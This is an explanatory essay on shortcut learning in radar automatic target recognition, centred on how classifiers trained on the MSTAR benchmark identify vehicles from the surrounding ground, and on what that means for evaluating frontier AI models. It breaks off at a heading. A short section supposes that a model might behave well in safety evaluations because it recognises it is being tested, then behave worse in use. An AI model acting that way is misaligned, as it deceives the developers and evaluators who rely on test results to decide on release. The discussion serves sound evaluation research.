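# Shortcut learning in radar target recognition and its lessons for evaluating frontier AI models

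## Radar images, recognition benchmarks and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to get test answers right by using a cue other than the one the test's makers intended. Radar target recognition is one of the longest-documented cases. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried on a moving aircraft or satellite, combines many echoes into a detailed image of the ground, day or night. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software names the type of object in a sensor image. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested radar ATR mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) puts the accuracy of current neural networks on the standard MSTAR test at about 99%, although the surrounding ground alone is enough to identify most of the vehicles.

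The same doubt applies to tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A high score may come from the ability the test is meant to measure, or from something easier.

### What a radar image of a vehicle contains

An ordinary radar measures distance well but direction badly. It finds distance by timing the echo of a pulse, but its beam spreads, so two objects side by side within it merge into one. A narrower beam needs a wider antenna. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, roughly that of the radar used for MSTAR, separating objects one metre apart would take an antenna 30 metres wide if they are one kilometre away, and 300 metres wide if they are ten kilometres away.

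SAR gets round this by moving a small antenna along the flight path and sending pulses from one position after another. A computer then combines the echoes as if a single very long antenna had received them. *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* (Doerry and Bickel, 2024) describes the result as a spatial map whose pixels represent how strongly each part of the scene reflects. Darkness doesn't affect the image because the radar supplies its own illumination.

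Metal reflects radar strongly, but only where its shape sends the energy back towards the antenna, as corners and edges tend to do. Raynal and Bickel point out in *Imaging radar performance analysis using product dark regions* that a flat plate facing elsewhere returns almost nothing and looks as dark as still water. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, with little of the filled-in outline that a photograph would show. The arrangement of the points changes with the azimuth, the compass direction from which the radar views the vehicle. Some points match no part of the vehicle. Doerry and Bickel reproduce an image in which a tank with one gun barrel appears to have three, the extra two being echoes that also bounced off the ground.

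Behind the vehicle lies a shadow. The vehicle keeps the pulse from reaching the ground there, and since no energy comes back, the area stays dark, as Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains. Raynal (2015), in *Leveraging the Information in the Shadows of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, values shadows because they trace a target's shape and dimensions in a way that looks familiar to people used to photographs. How long the shadow is depends on the height of the vehicle and on the depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the radar looks down. (The radar-satellite company ICEYE distinguishes this from the grazing angle, which lies between the line of sight and the ground surface. Over flat ground the two are equal.) The last ray to clear the roof comes down at the depression angle and forms a right triangle with the vehicle's height and the shadow on the ground,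 so that

shadow length = height / tan(depression angle)

For a vehicle 3 metres high and an angle of 15° (tangent 0.268), this gives a shadow about 11 metres long, longer than most vehicles. At 45° the shadow is only 3 metres long. Real vehicles are thicker than the upright line in this triangle. Raynal notes that a vehicle's depth along the line of sight lengthens the shadow, while its extent across the line of sight sets the shadow's width.

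The rest of the picture is clutter, meaning echoes from the ground and vegetation. It looks grainy, an effect called speckle, because each pixel adds up the echoes of many stalks and stones too small to show separately. These echoes reinforce one another in some pixels and partly cancel in others, so even a uniform meadow looks mottled. A person looking for a tank tends to dismiss clutter as noise, but a classifier receives the tank and the clutter as numbers in the same grid, with nothing to mark which numbers depict the tank.

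The depression angle changes all of these elements at once. A steeper view shortens the shadow, increases layover (the displacement of tall objects' tops in the image) and brightens the ground. Doerry and Bickel cite a rule of thumb that clutter reflectivity grows in proportion to the sine of the grazing angle, which would make a field reflect about 2.7 times as strongly at 45° as at 15°.

### Recognition benchmarks and operating conditions

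People can learn to read such images, but Raynal stresses that doing so takes extensive training and delays decisions. There are also a lot of images to read. Raynal and Bickel report that a three-hour flight with one of Sandia National Laboratories' radar systems can easily yield 10,000 image products. These problems have led to interest in automation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in 1993. Its software first discards ground that obviously holds no target, then separates real targets from false alarms in what remains, and finally names the type of target. Benchmarks such as MSTAR cover only the naming step, because they start from chips, small images each already cut out around one vehicle.

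ATR has civilian uses, such as disaster assessment and emergency rescue, but MSTAR grew out of a military programme, and the consequences of an error are easiest to see in military use. Its ten target types include tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. A force that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may attack a civilian driver, and one that mistakes the anti-aircraft gun for a truck may send an aircraft within the gun's range. Accuracy that comes from recognising the grass at a test site doesn't protect against either mistake, because the next vehicle will be on different ground.

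A recognition benchmark consists of chips, each labeled with its correct type. Researchers divide them into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The researchers then run the network on the test chips, which were not used in training, and the share of correct answers is the accuracy. Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common types and 2.5% for forty.

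Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of automatic target recognition with synthetic aperture radar still rely on the MSTAR dataset. They count 14,557 images in MSTAR, with a resolution of 0.3 metres and the vehicle in the centre.

The benchmark's difficulty depends on how the chips are split between the training and test sets. Shaya credits the usual protocols to Ross and colleagues (1998). Under the standard operating condition (SOC), the test images closely resemble the training images. Networks train on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on chips taken at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a version of SOC with 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips. Each target type in that version is represented by one vehicle with one serial number, so the T-72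 tank in the test set is the same tank the network trained on.

An extended operating condition (EOC) is a split in which the test images differ from the training images in a stated way. A common one trains on four vehicle types at 17° and tests on them at 30°. The term is older than the 1998 protocols. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, used it for a much wider list of conditions meant to reflect the battlefield: moving parts in different positions, partial concealment, and differences between individual vehicles of one type. The MSTAR programme was developing recognition software that uses a model to predict how a target would look in a given situation. They wrote that methods that instead compare an image with recorded examples work only in the situations those examples cover. Neural networks trained on chips also learn from recorded examples, and SOC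 tests them barely beyond those examples.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of real use. A decision rule is the relation between input and answer that a network has learned. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, which is called overfitting and is what an ordinary test set is meant to detect. The intended rule and shortcuts both pass this test, so only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish them.

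Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over these alternatives. A convolutional network, a kind common in image recognition, could not have used position as a shortcut because of its design, so the outcome depends on the type of network as well as the data.

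A hypothetical radar case shows why a test set from the same collection cannot reveal a shortcut. A team images tanks on a rough field and trucks on a mown one, collecting 400 chips of each. It uses 300 of each, picked at random, for training and the other 100 of each for testing. Two rules could be used to classify the chips. The vehicle rule always identifies the vehicle correctly from the vehicle itself, while the ground rule uses only the ground and labels a chip "tank" wherever the ground is rough.

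| Chips | Vehicle rule | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| 600 training chips | 100% | 100% |
| 200 test chips from the same two fields | 100% | 100% |
| New chips, each type half on rough and half on mown ground | 100% | 50% |
| New chips, tanks on mown ground and trucks on rough | 100% | 0% |

Ten thousand more test chips from the same two fields would not help distinguish the two rules. Wherever vehicle type and ground always match, both rules give the same answer for every chip and so get the same score. Even an imperfect match can hide the difference. If 5% of the vehicles of each type were on the other field, the ground rule would still score 95% and look like a slightly imperfect vehicle recogniser. SOC is close to this situation because changing the viewing angle by two degrees does not separate a vehicle from its patch of ground. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not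 solve the problem either, because systematic biases persist in them.

A network can learn to identify a vehicle from the ground around it because training rewards any answer that matches the label, however the network reaches it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) reviews two further explanations: networks tend to use whichever cue is simpler to learn, and they tend to use an unintended cue when the intended one is noisier. Both seem plausible for radar, where a vehicle's bright points rearrange with every change of azimuth and the texture of the ground probably changes much less.

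It is fair to object to calling the ground a shortcut, because context is evidence and people use it too. Geirhos and colleagues mention that human observers react faster to an object in its expected surroundings. Steinmann and colleagues grant that the task decides which features are relevant, and they separate correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data were sampled. Waterbirds really are found on water more often than landbirds are, so a classifier that relies on water will get some birds wrong but has learned something true. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation exists only in the dataset. The link between a tank and the piece of meadow where a measurement team parked it is also of this second kind, so a program that relies on the meadow has learned where the team parked its vehicles.

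The idea of a shortcut also applies to tests that have no training set of their own. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a student learning a chapter by rote and then doing well on a multiple-choice exam. In this broader sense, a shortcut is any cue or method that produces correct answers on a test without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Correcting a score for guessing

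One way to look for a shortcut is a partial-input control, which withholds information that the intended solution needs and measures how much of the score remains. In radar, this is usually a background-only control, in which the classifier gets the surroundings with the vehicle blanked out. A target-only control keeps the vehicle and blanks out the surroundings.

Raw accuracies from such controls are hard to compare, because blind guessing earns 50% on a test with two possible answers and 2.5% on a test with forty. The chance-corrected score removes that difference:

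chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect result and negative for anything worse than guessing. To derive the formula, suppose a program can identify a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the expression above. For example, suppose a program scores 70% in a hypothetical background-only control with four vehicle types, where chance is 25%. Its corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. With the vehicle hidden, it does as well as a program that can identify the type in six chips out of ten and guesses on the other four. Real classifiers rarely fit this model exactly. They can rule out two types without separating the other two, so the score works better as a common scale than as a literal count of the items a program can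 identify.

### Tests of frontier models

Two kinds of test matter most for frontier models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with weapons or hacking. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing harmful requests or not deceiving users. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Outside evaluators and regulators use them to judge whether those decisions were sound.

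Shortcuts can make a developer too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on the evaluation. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model may be able to pick the right answers to questions about pathogens from the way the options are worded. Its score may then overstate its knowledge, and the developer may restrict a model that poses little risk. In a safety evaluation, a model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. If it behaves worse in use, the developer may have released a model that it should have held back.

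## The 2004 study that classified vehicles from the ground around them

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004), in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, found that classification of MSTAR's vehicles became less accurate once they separated the vehicles from the surrounding ground and shadows. This suggested that the classifiers had been using the ground, in part, to identify the vehicles. They did so partly because of how such classifiers work and partly because of how the MSTAR programme gathered its images.

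### The MSTAR flights

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme and released part of its data to the public in the late 1990s. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross trace the public vehicle images to two of the programme's data collections, one in September 1995 near Huntsville, Alabama, and the other in November 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Both used a radar from Sandia National Laboratories with a resolution of one foot. The paper also lists the number of public images for each vehicle and depression angle.

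The vehicles stood on grass, and the radar viewed each of them from all sides. For the 2S1, a self-propelled gun, the inventory lists 299 chips at a depression angle of 17° and 274 at 15°, or roughly one for every 1.2° or 1.3° of azimuth. SOC trains on the 17° chips and tests on the 15° chips, so nearly every test chip has a training chip that shows the same vehicle from a slightly steeper angle and within about a degree of the same azimuth. If nobody moved the vehicle between the two passes, both chips also show the same ruts, stones and clumps of grass around it.

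Even the speckle may partly repeat from one chip to another. To separate points 0.3 metres apart at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a SAR has to combine echoes over an arc of about 3° around the target (the wavelength divided by twice the resolution is 0.05 radians). Two chips taken one degree apart in azimuth share about two thirds of that arc, so the echoes from small stalks and stones add up in similar ways. The change in depression angle and any wind in the grass would make the speckle less similar.

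### Why each vehicle type had its own ground

For the ground to provide a shortcut, it has to differ from one vehicle type to the next as well as repeat. If every vehicle had stood on the same spot under the same conditions, the clutter would have looked alike for all of them and wouldn't have helped tell them apart.

Some of the difference probably comes from the use of two sites. The first collection contains only depression angles of 15° and 17°, so the vehicles with chips at 30° and 45° must have been in Florida. These are the 2S1, the BRDM-2 scout car, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun and one of the T-72 tanks. Each has just under 300 chips at 17° and about 274 at 15°, as do the T-62 tank, the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck. The BMP-2 and BTR-70 armoured carriers and three other T-72s have only about 230 at 17° and 195 at 15°, and these vehicles most likely came from Alabama. More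 than three quarters of the public vehicle chips would then be from Florida, which fits what Liu and colleagues say, that MSTAR includes three grasslands but most of the public images come from one location.

A program could use the site to narrow down the type, but not to tell apart the half dozen types in Florida. For a program to do that, the ground must have differed from vehicle to vehicle within the site. Perhaps each vehicle stayed in its own parking place throughout the collection, which would fit Shaya's description of the clutter in the training and test images as identical. The inventory doesn't record where each vehicle stood or whether anyone moved it between passes. Soil moisture, the time of day or image processing could also have given each type's chips a characteristic brightness, which a classifier could use without matching a particular patch of grass.

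The chip files may hold part of the answer. Wise and colleagues built AdaptSAPS, a set of test problems for target-detection programs, from MSTAR data. They asked users not to let their programs exploit the site, time, latitude and longitude in the file headers. They took no such precaution with the pixels. They assumed that a chip's collection made no significant difference and ignored it when dividing up the data.

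Chip size could also give away the target. Liu and colleagues give a range of 128 to 193 pixels for MSTAR, while Wise and colleagues list chips as small as 54 by 54. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips, including 2,539 of Slicy, a reference object that most recognition studies leave out. Without Slicy, the total is 14,557, exactly the number Liu and colleagues give. The smallest chips therefore almost certainly show Slicy, and in that one case chip size reveals the target.

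For the ten vehicles, both papers give only the overall range of chip sizes, so they don't show whether chip size varies with vehicle type. Anyone with the data could check by listing the dimensions of the files. If size does vary with type, padding small chips with zeros to make them all equal would preserve the cue in the width of the padding. Cropping every chip to the same size removes the cue. Shaya kept only the central 128 by 128 pixels of each chip, so chip size can't explain why that study's networks succeeded with the vehicle hidden.

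### How a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the ground

Schumacher and Rosenbach compared several classifiers. The influence of the ground is easiest to follow in the simplest of them, called nearest neighbour. It has no training in the usual sense. It stores all the training chips with their labels, measures how far a new chip is from each of them, and gives the new chip the label of the closest one. The usual distance between a new chip x and a stored chip y, each with n pixels, is

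d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

where x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel of x, and so on. Each pixel counts equally in this sum, whether it depicts a gun barrel or a tuft of grass. There are also far more grass pixels. A vehicle 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 25 square metres, whereas Wise and colleagues put the area of a typical chip at a few hundred. The vehicle's own pixels are brighter, so their differences tend to be larger, but the ground contributes more than nine tenths of the terms (some of them in shadow).

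In a made-up example with four pixels, the first pixel belongs to the vehicle and the other three to the ground. The new chip shows a tank.

| Chip | Vehicle pixel | Ground pixels | Distance from new chip | Distance without vehicle pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip (tank) | 9 | 2, 5, 1 | | |
| Stored tank | 4 | 2, 5, 2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Stored truck | 8 | 5, 1, 4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

From the vehicle pixel alone, the classifier would choose "truck", since 9 is closer to 8 than to 4. A bright point on a tank can easily fade like this when the view changes by a degree or two. Adding the ground pixels makes the classifier choose "tank", but only by a small margin. With the vehicle pixel removed, the stored tank is the closer match by a wide margin. So for this kind of classifier, removing the vehicle can make the task easier, provided the same vehicle stood on the same ground in both chips.

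### The effect of removing clutter and shadow

Schumacher and Rosenbach tested how much clutter and shadow mattered by separating the target from both, a step known as segmentation, and found that accuracy fell. If the classifiers had been relying on the vehicle alone, removing the clutter and shadow should have left their accuracy unchanged or even improved it, because ground that carries no information about the vehicle type only adds noise.

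The drop is only a hint that the ground was a shortcut, and Schumacher and Rosenbach treated it as one. Some of the drop may be due to the loss of the shadow, which is legitimate evidence because the vehicle's shape produces it. They suggested using the shadow as additional information, depending on the depression angle. Imperfect segmentation may also have contributed. Software that trims a chip down to the vehicle can cut off a gun barrel or a faint edge along with the grass, leaving the classifier with less of the vehicle to use.

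A background-only control avoids both complications because it tests the clutter by itself. A high score shows that the ground is enough to identify the vehicle, but it usually doesn't show that the classifier relies on the ground when the vehicle is also present. This is much less of a problem for nearest neighbour, because its distance formula includes every part of the picture, so clutter that is enough to identify a vehicle will also influence the answers on whole images. Neural networks can learn to give a region little weight, so for them the question needs separate experiments.

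### Whether the outline of a missing vehicle gives it away

A background-only control has to remove the vehicle without revealing its shape. If the blanked-out area follows the vehicle's contour, the "clutter-only" image still contains the vehicle's silhouette, and a long silhouette suggests a tank rather than a scout car. The distance formula would pick up this difference because it compares blank pixels with grass wherever two blanked-out areas don't overlap.

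Stray echoes are a related worry. Segmentation is never perfect, and some of the vehicle's energy may remain in pixels labelled as ground.

The direct test would be to give the classifier only a black-and-white map of the hole and see how often it named the right vehicle. Hiding an area of the same size and shape on every chip also avoids the problem. Shaya did this in 2026 and still got 73.3% on ten types from a narrow frame of clutter. So a classifier can identify MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them without help from an outline.

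### The QinetiQ images

Schumacher and Rosenbach repeated the analysis on images from field measurements by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. Liu and colleagues list this dataset as 4,006 airborne X-band images of nine vehicle types, with the same 0.3-metre resolution as MSTAR. Its vehicles are off-centre and the background clutter is stronger, so it is closer to the conditions in which a recognition system would be used.

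Classification rates were considerably lower than on the original MSTAR chips, as Schumacher and Rosenbach had expected. As with MSTAR, accuracy fell further when they separated the target from its clutter and shadow. The same alternative explanations apply, but the result makes it less likely that the problem was limited to one American dataset.

Off-centre vehicles should make the ground harder to exploit, because the ground shifts within the frame too, and a distance that compares pixels position by position is bad at recognising shifted ground. That doesn't make such data safe, because a classifier that tolerates shifts might exploit the same clutter more effectively.

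### Centred vehicles

In 2004, published classification rates for MSTAR were already between 97% and 100%. Schumacher and Rosenbach attributed this to the quality of the chips, which had good contrast, almost exact scaling and centred vehicles. They degraded each of these in turn by adding noise, introducing scale errors across the line of sight, and moving the vehicles off-centre. Accuracy dropped considerably each time.

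Even a small shift between two images can spoil a pixel-by-pixel comparison. If each pixel covers one resolution cell, a ten-pixel shift at MSTAR's resolution is about 3 metres, roughly the width of a tank. That shift is enough to line up the bright points of one vehicle with the empty ground next to another.

Centring helps in a different way from clutter. Every MSTAR vehicle is in the middle of its chip, so its position there can't be used to identify its type. But centring lines up the new chip with the stored ones, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison needs and can't do. It lines up the surrounding ground as well, so the drop in the off-centre test doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy had come from the vehicle and how much from the clutter. A program that compared only the vehicles, pixel by pixel, would have lost accuracy too.

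The test does show that the benchmark supplies the vehicle's position, which a system in the field would have to work out. In the field, a detection program finds the vehicle first, and it may well be a few pixels off. Some later methods have also benefited from centring. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, describe one that summarises each image with a set of mathematical moments. They note that these moments sample the centre of the image more densely, which improves performance because the target is there.

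Better software can reduce the problem of bad centring. A program can find the bright cluster in a chip and move it to the middle, and Schumacher and Rosenbach recovered some of the lost accuracy by changing how they extracted features from the degraded images. It is harder to see what processing could do, short of removing the ground, about a test set in which the ground always indicates which vehicle is present.

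### The call for independent test data

Schumacher and Rosenbach concluded from the clutter results that classifying the real target requires strict separation of target and clutter. They also concluded that researchers should measure the targets independently and, if possible, at different locations, so that the clutter in the test data doesn't correlate with the clutter in the training data. They compared nearest neighbour, several support vector machines and another classifier called HNetEL, and judged that data collection, preprocessing and feature extraction deserve more effort than the choice of classifier.

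The demand for different locations is the stronger of the two, because new flights over vehicles that haven't moved will record the same ground around each one. But breaking the link between vehicle and ground completely would be expensive, since a team would have to drive every vehicle to several sites and fly the full set of angles at each. Segmentation costs much less, but it relies on software to find the edge of the vehicle, and any error lets some of the ground back in.

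Concern about independence predates the 2004 study. Ross and Mossing (1999), describing how the MSTAR programme evaluated its own software, wrote that it had gained "a more mature understanding of the critical aspects of independence in evaluation". But the standard split, which became the benchmark for everyone else, lets the ground in the test chips match the ground in the training chips.

The 2004 study came from a NATO research group, SET-053, which had started with MSTAR because the member nations' own datasets differed too much from one another. According to the group's final report, *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008), the group brought together specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations. The study's warning therefore reached people who would build or buy such systems.

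Schumacher and Schiller published a follow-up in 2005. According to Shaya, the two papers together showed that several recognition methods, not just nearest neighbour, reached high scores by using clutter that was identical in MSTAR's training and test images. The papers also warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions.

Other researchers slowly took notice. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, pointed to good classification of hidden targets as a sign of bias in MSTAR. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf called the correlated background one of the dataset's major flaws. They added that researchers who try to avoid it crop the chips to different sizes, which makes their results hard to compare, and that the cropped patches may still contain some ground. They nevertheless described MSTAR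 as the field's standard benchmark, and it was still attracting more citations every year.

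## What neural networks use in MSTAR images

Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a neural network can learn to ignore the ground. Whether the ground in MSTAR images contains enough information to identify the vehicle is therefore a separate question from whether a network trained on whole images uses that information. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by hiding parts of the images. What they learn depends on whether they also hide those parts during training.

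### Masking with and without retraining

If researchers mask the training and test images in the same way, the network learns to work with only what remains visible. Its accuracy then indicates how much information about the vehicle type the visible part contains. If they mask only the test images, they are testing how well a network trained on whole images performs without something it may rely on.

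These two procedures can give very different results. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out everything except the vehicle in the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 34%. Shaya trained and tested on chips that showed only a central square containing the vehicle, and accuracy was 98.5%. Both results can be correct, because the vehicle seems to provide nearly all the information a network needs, but a network trained on whole images can fail to use that information.

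The two studies also masked the images differently. Shaya's square was 64 pixels wide. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) put the MSTAR vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so more than half of the square was ground and shadow. But a tighter mask gives much the same result if the network trains with it. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained and tested a network on vehicles cut out along their outlines, and it reached 97.3%. Most of the gap between 34% and 98.5% therefore seems to come from retraining.

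Blacking out part of a radar image can cause errors by itself, because pixels with a value of zero look like deep shadow. In the whole chips used for training, large dark areas appear only behind vehicles, and none has a sharp edge running all the way around a tank. The network must still classify the masked image as one of the ten types, and its answer may have little to do with what remains visible.

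*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A network trained on intact photographs had an accuracy of 76.7%, which fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph were replaced with a constant value. A second network, trained and tested on photographs altered in this way, scored 63.5%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

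They also built an artificial dataset with sixteen input values, only four of which carried information about the answer. When they removed the twelve useless values first, accuracy dropped quickly unless they retrained the model. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the four useful values.

Retraining has its own drawback because it produces a different network. A network trained only on grass may learn patterns that a network with access to the vehicle would not. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one compromise, which is to train a single network with random parts of its images hidden so that it can handle gaps. The MSTAR studies mostly use one of the two plain methods.

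### One network, region by region

Belloni and colleagues took AlexNet, an older network already trained on photographs, and trained it further on MSTAR. They then used SARbake, a public set of outlines that divides each chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter, to black out every combination of the three regions in the test images. The table gives the percentage of chips the network still classified correctly.

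| Type | Whole chip | Vehicle only | Shadow only | Clutter only | Vehicle hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 97 | 4 |
| BMP-2 | 96 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| BRDM-2 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 88 | 13 | 9 |
| BTR-60 | 97 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 23 |
| BTR-70 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 70 | 29 | 98 | 5 |
| D7 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 87 |
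| T-62 | 99 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| T-72 | 97 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| ZIL-131 | 97 | 36 | 48 | 97 | 97 | 74 | 34 |
| ZSU-23/4 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 99 |
| All | 98 | 34 | 16 | 23 | 27 | 65 | 33 |

Overall, hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between vehicle types. The network recognised the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone 99% of the time and the D7 bulldozer 88% of the time, so it had clearly learned what those two look like. For the 2S1 and the T-72, it needed both the vehicle and the clutter, and got at most 17% right when either was missing.

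With the vehicle removed from the images, accuracy remained high for two types: the ZIL-131 truck (97%) and the BRDM-2 scout car (88%). The truck's score may be uninformative because, as Belloni and colleagues suggest, the network may choose "ZIL" whenever it is unsure. A network that gave this answer to every confusing image would score 100% on trucks without recognising any. The BRDM-2 is better evidence that the network uses information outside the vehicle, as is the BTR-70, which it identified from clutter alone in 70% of cases. Belloni and colleagues attribute the BTR-70's score to matching ground in the training and test images.

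Some of the numbers, though, fall when part of the image is restored. The BTR-70's drops from 70% to 29% when the shadow is put back, and the D7's drops from 88% to 15% when the clutter is put back next to the vehicle. Restoring part of the image can't remove information, so these drops must come from how the network reacts to unfamiliar mixtures of image and black. It is therefore risky to treat any single cell of the table as a measure of how much the network "uses" a region.

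A second experiment disturbed the images much less. Belloni and colleagues turned all the vehicles to face the same way, slid a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the images, and recorded how often the network was still right at each position. For most tanks and armoured carriers, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret or the highest part of the vehicle. For the BRDM-2 and BTR-70, covering the background reduced accuracy more than covering parts of the vehicle. A second network, trained without the randomly shifted images used to train the first, seemed to depend on the background for the 2S1 and the ZIL-131 as well. A small square can miss features that a network uses, because a network that recognises a truck by both its cab and its cargo bed can still identify it when only one is covered.

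Some of the information in the clutter may come from the vehicle itself. Echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can appear outside the vehicle's outline, and Belloni and colleagues point out that these echoes carry information about its height and structure. A network that uses them is using information about the vehicle, even if the mask labels those pixels as clutter.

### Training on the ground alone

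Shaya's background-only runs hid the target behind a fixed-size square, so the network could not use the target's outline. The square was also large enough to hide most of the stray echoes. Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on photographs, and trained it on 3,671 chips and tested it on 3,203. Shaya repeated the training three times for each kind of input, with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices made during training) each time.

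The network averaged 99.1% accuracy on whole chips. It still scored 74.9% with the central 64 by 64 pixels set to zero, and 73.3% with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, which left only a frame 16 pixels wide from each 128-pixel chip. Corrected for guessing among ten types, 73.3% is 0.70. Scores differed by around one percentage point between seeds, so luck in training doesn't explain the result. Exact pixel matching also seems unnecessary, because Shaya shifted the images by up to eight pixels and mirrored some of them during training.

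The result might have depended on using large pretrained networks, so Shaya also trained a small network from scratch. It was much weaker, scoring 80.6% on whole chips, but it still scored 61.8% from the 16-pixel frame. When Shaya widened the mask to 112 pixels, leaving a frame eight pixels wide, the network scored 39.9%, four times chance.

The frame might contain more than ground, because shadows are long at these angles. Whether any shadow sticks out beyond the mask depends on how much ground one pixel covers. Belloni and colleagues give the vehicles' length as about 6 to 10 metres, which over roughly 40 pixels comes to between 0.15 and 0.25 metres per pixel. Taking 0.2 metres, the edge of the 96-pixel mask is 48 × 0.2 = 9.6 metres from the centre. If the vehicle's highest point is at the centre, its shadow reaches the edge when

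height = 9.6 × tan(15°) ≈ 2.6 metres

At the 17° used for training, the corresponding height is 2.9 metres, so probably only the tallest vehicles leave the tip of a shadow in the frame. For the 64-pixel mask, the height at 15° is only 1.7 metres, so nearly every vehicle's shadow extends into the visible area. The 74.9% therefore doesn't measure the clutter alone.

The 73.3% score is harder to explain by shadows. A vehicle has to be about 3 metres high for its shadow to extend past the 112-pixel mask. If the only information available were whether a shadow tip was present, the network could score at most 20%, by splitting the ten types into two groups and naming one type for each. The length and width of the tip would add something, but probably not another 50 points. Repeating the test with only the side of the frame nearest the radar, where the vehicle casts no shadow, would show whether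 shadows explain the score.

Two studies from 2018 had already examined the problem with neural networks. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui trained a network on clutter alone, with the vehicle and shadow removed. According to Peng and colleagues, its accuracy was above 40%. In *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image areas that most raised the network's score for a type. Shaya reports that their network, which was 97.6% accurate, relied on clutter for six of the ten types. They also obtained 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone.

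Heat maps are weaker evidence than they look. When Hooker and colleagues tested several popular ways of estimating which pixels matter, not including Grad-CAM, the basic methods did no better than picking pixels at random. The SARbake outlines are projections of 3D models of the vehicles, so they could reveal the vehicle type to a network trained on masked images.

The retrained results all show what a network can learn when it has no alternative. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. It matched ConvNeXt's 99.1% on whole chips but did better on the 96-pixel frame, at 79.2%. This shows that SARATR-X is better at exploiting the background when the vehicle is missing. Shaya concludes that it relies on the background more, but the test doesn't measure how much either network uses the background when the vehicle is visible.

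### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

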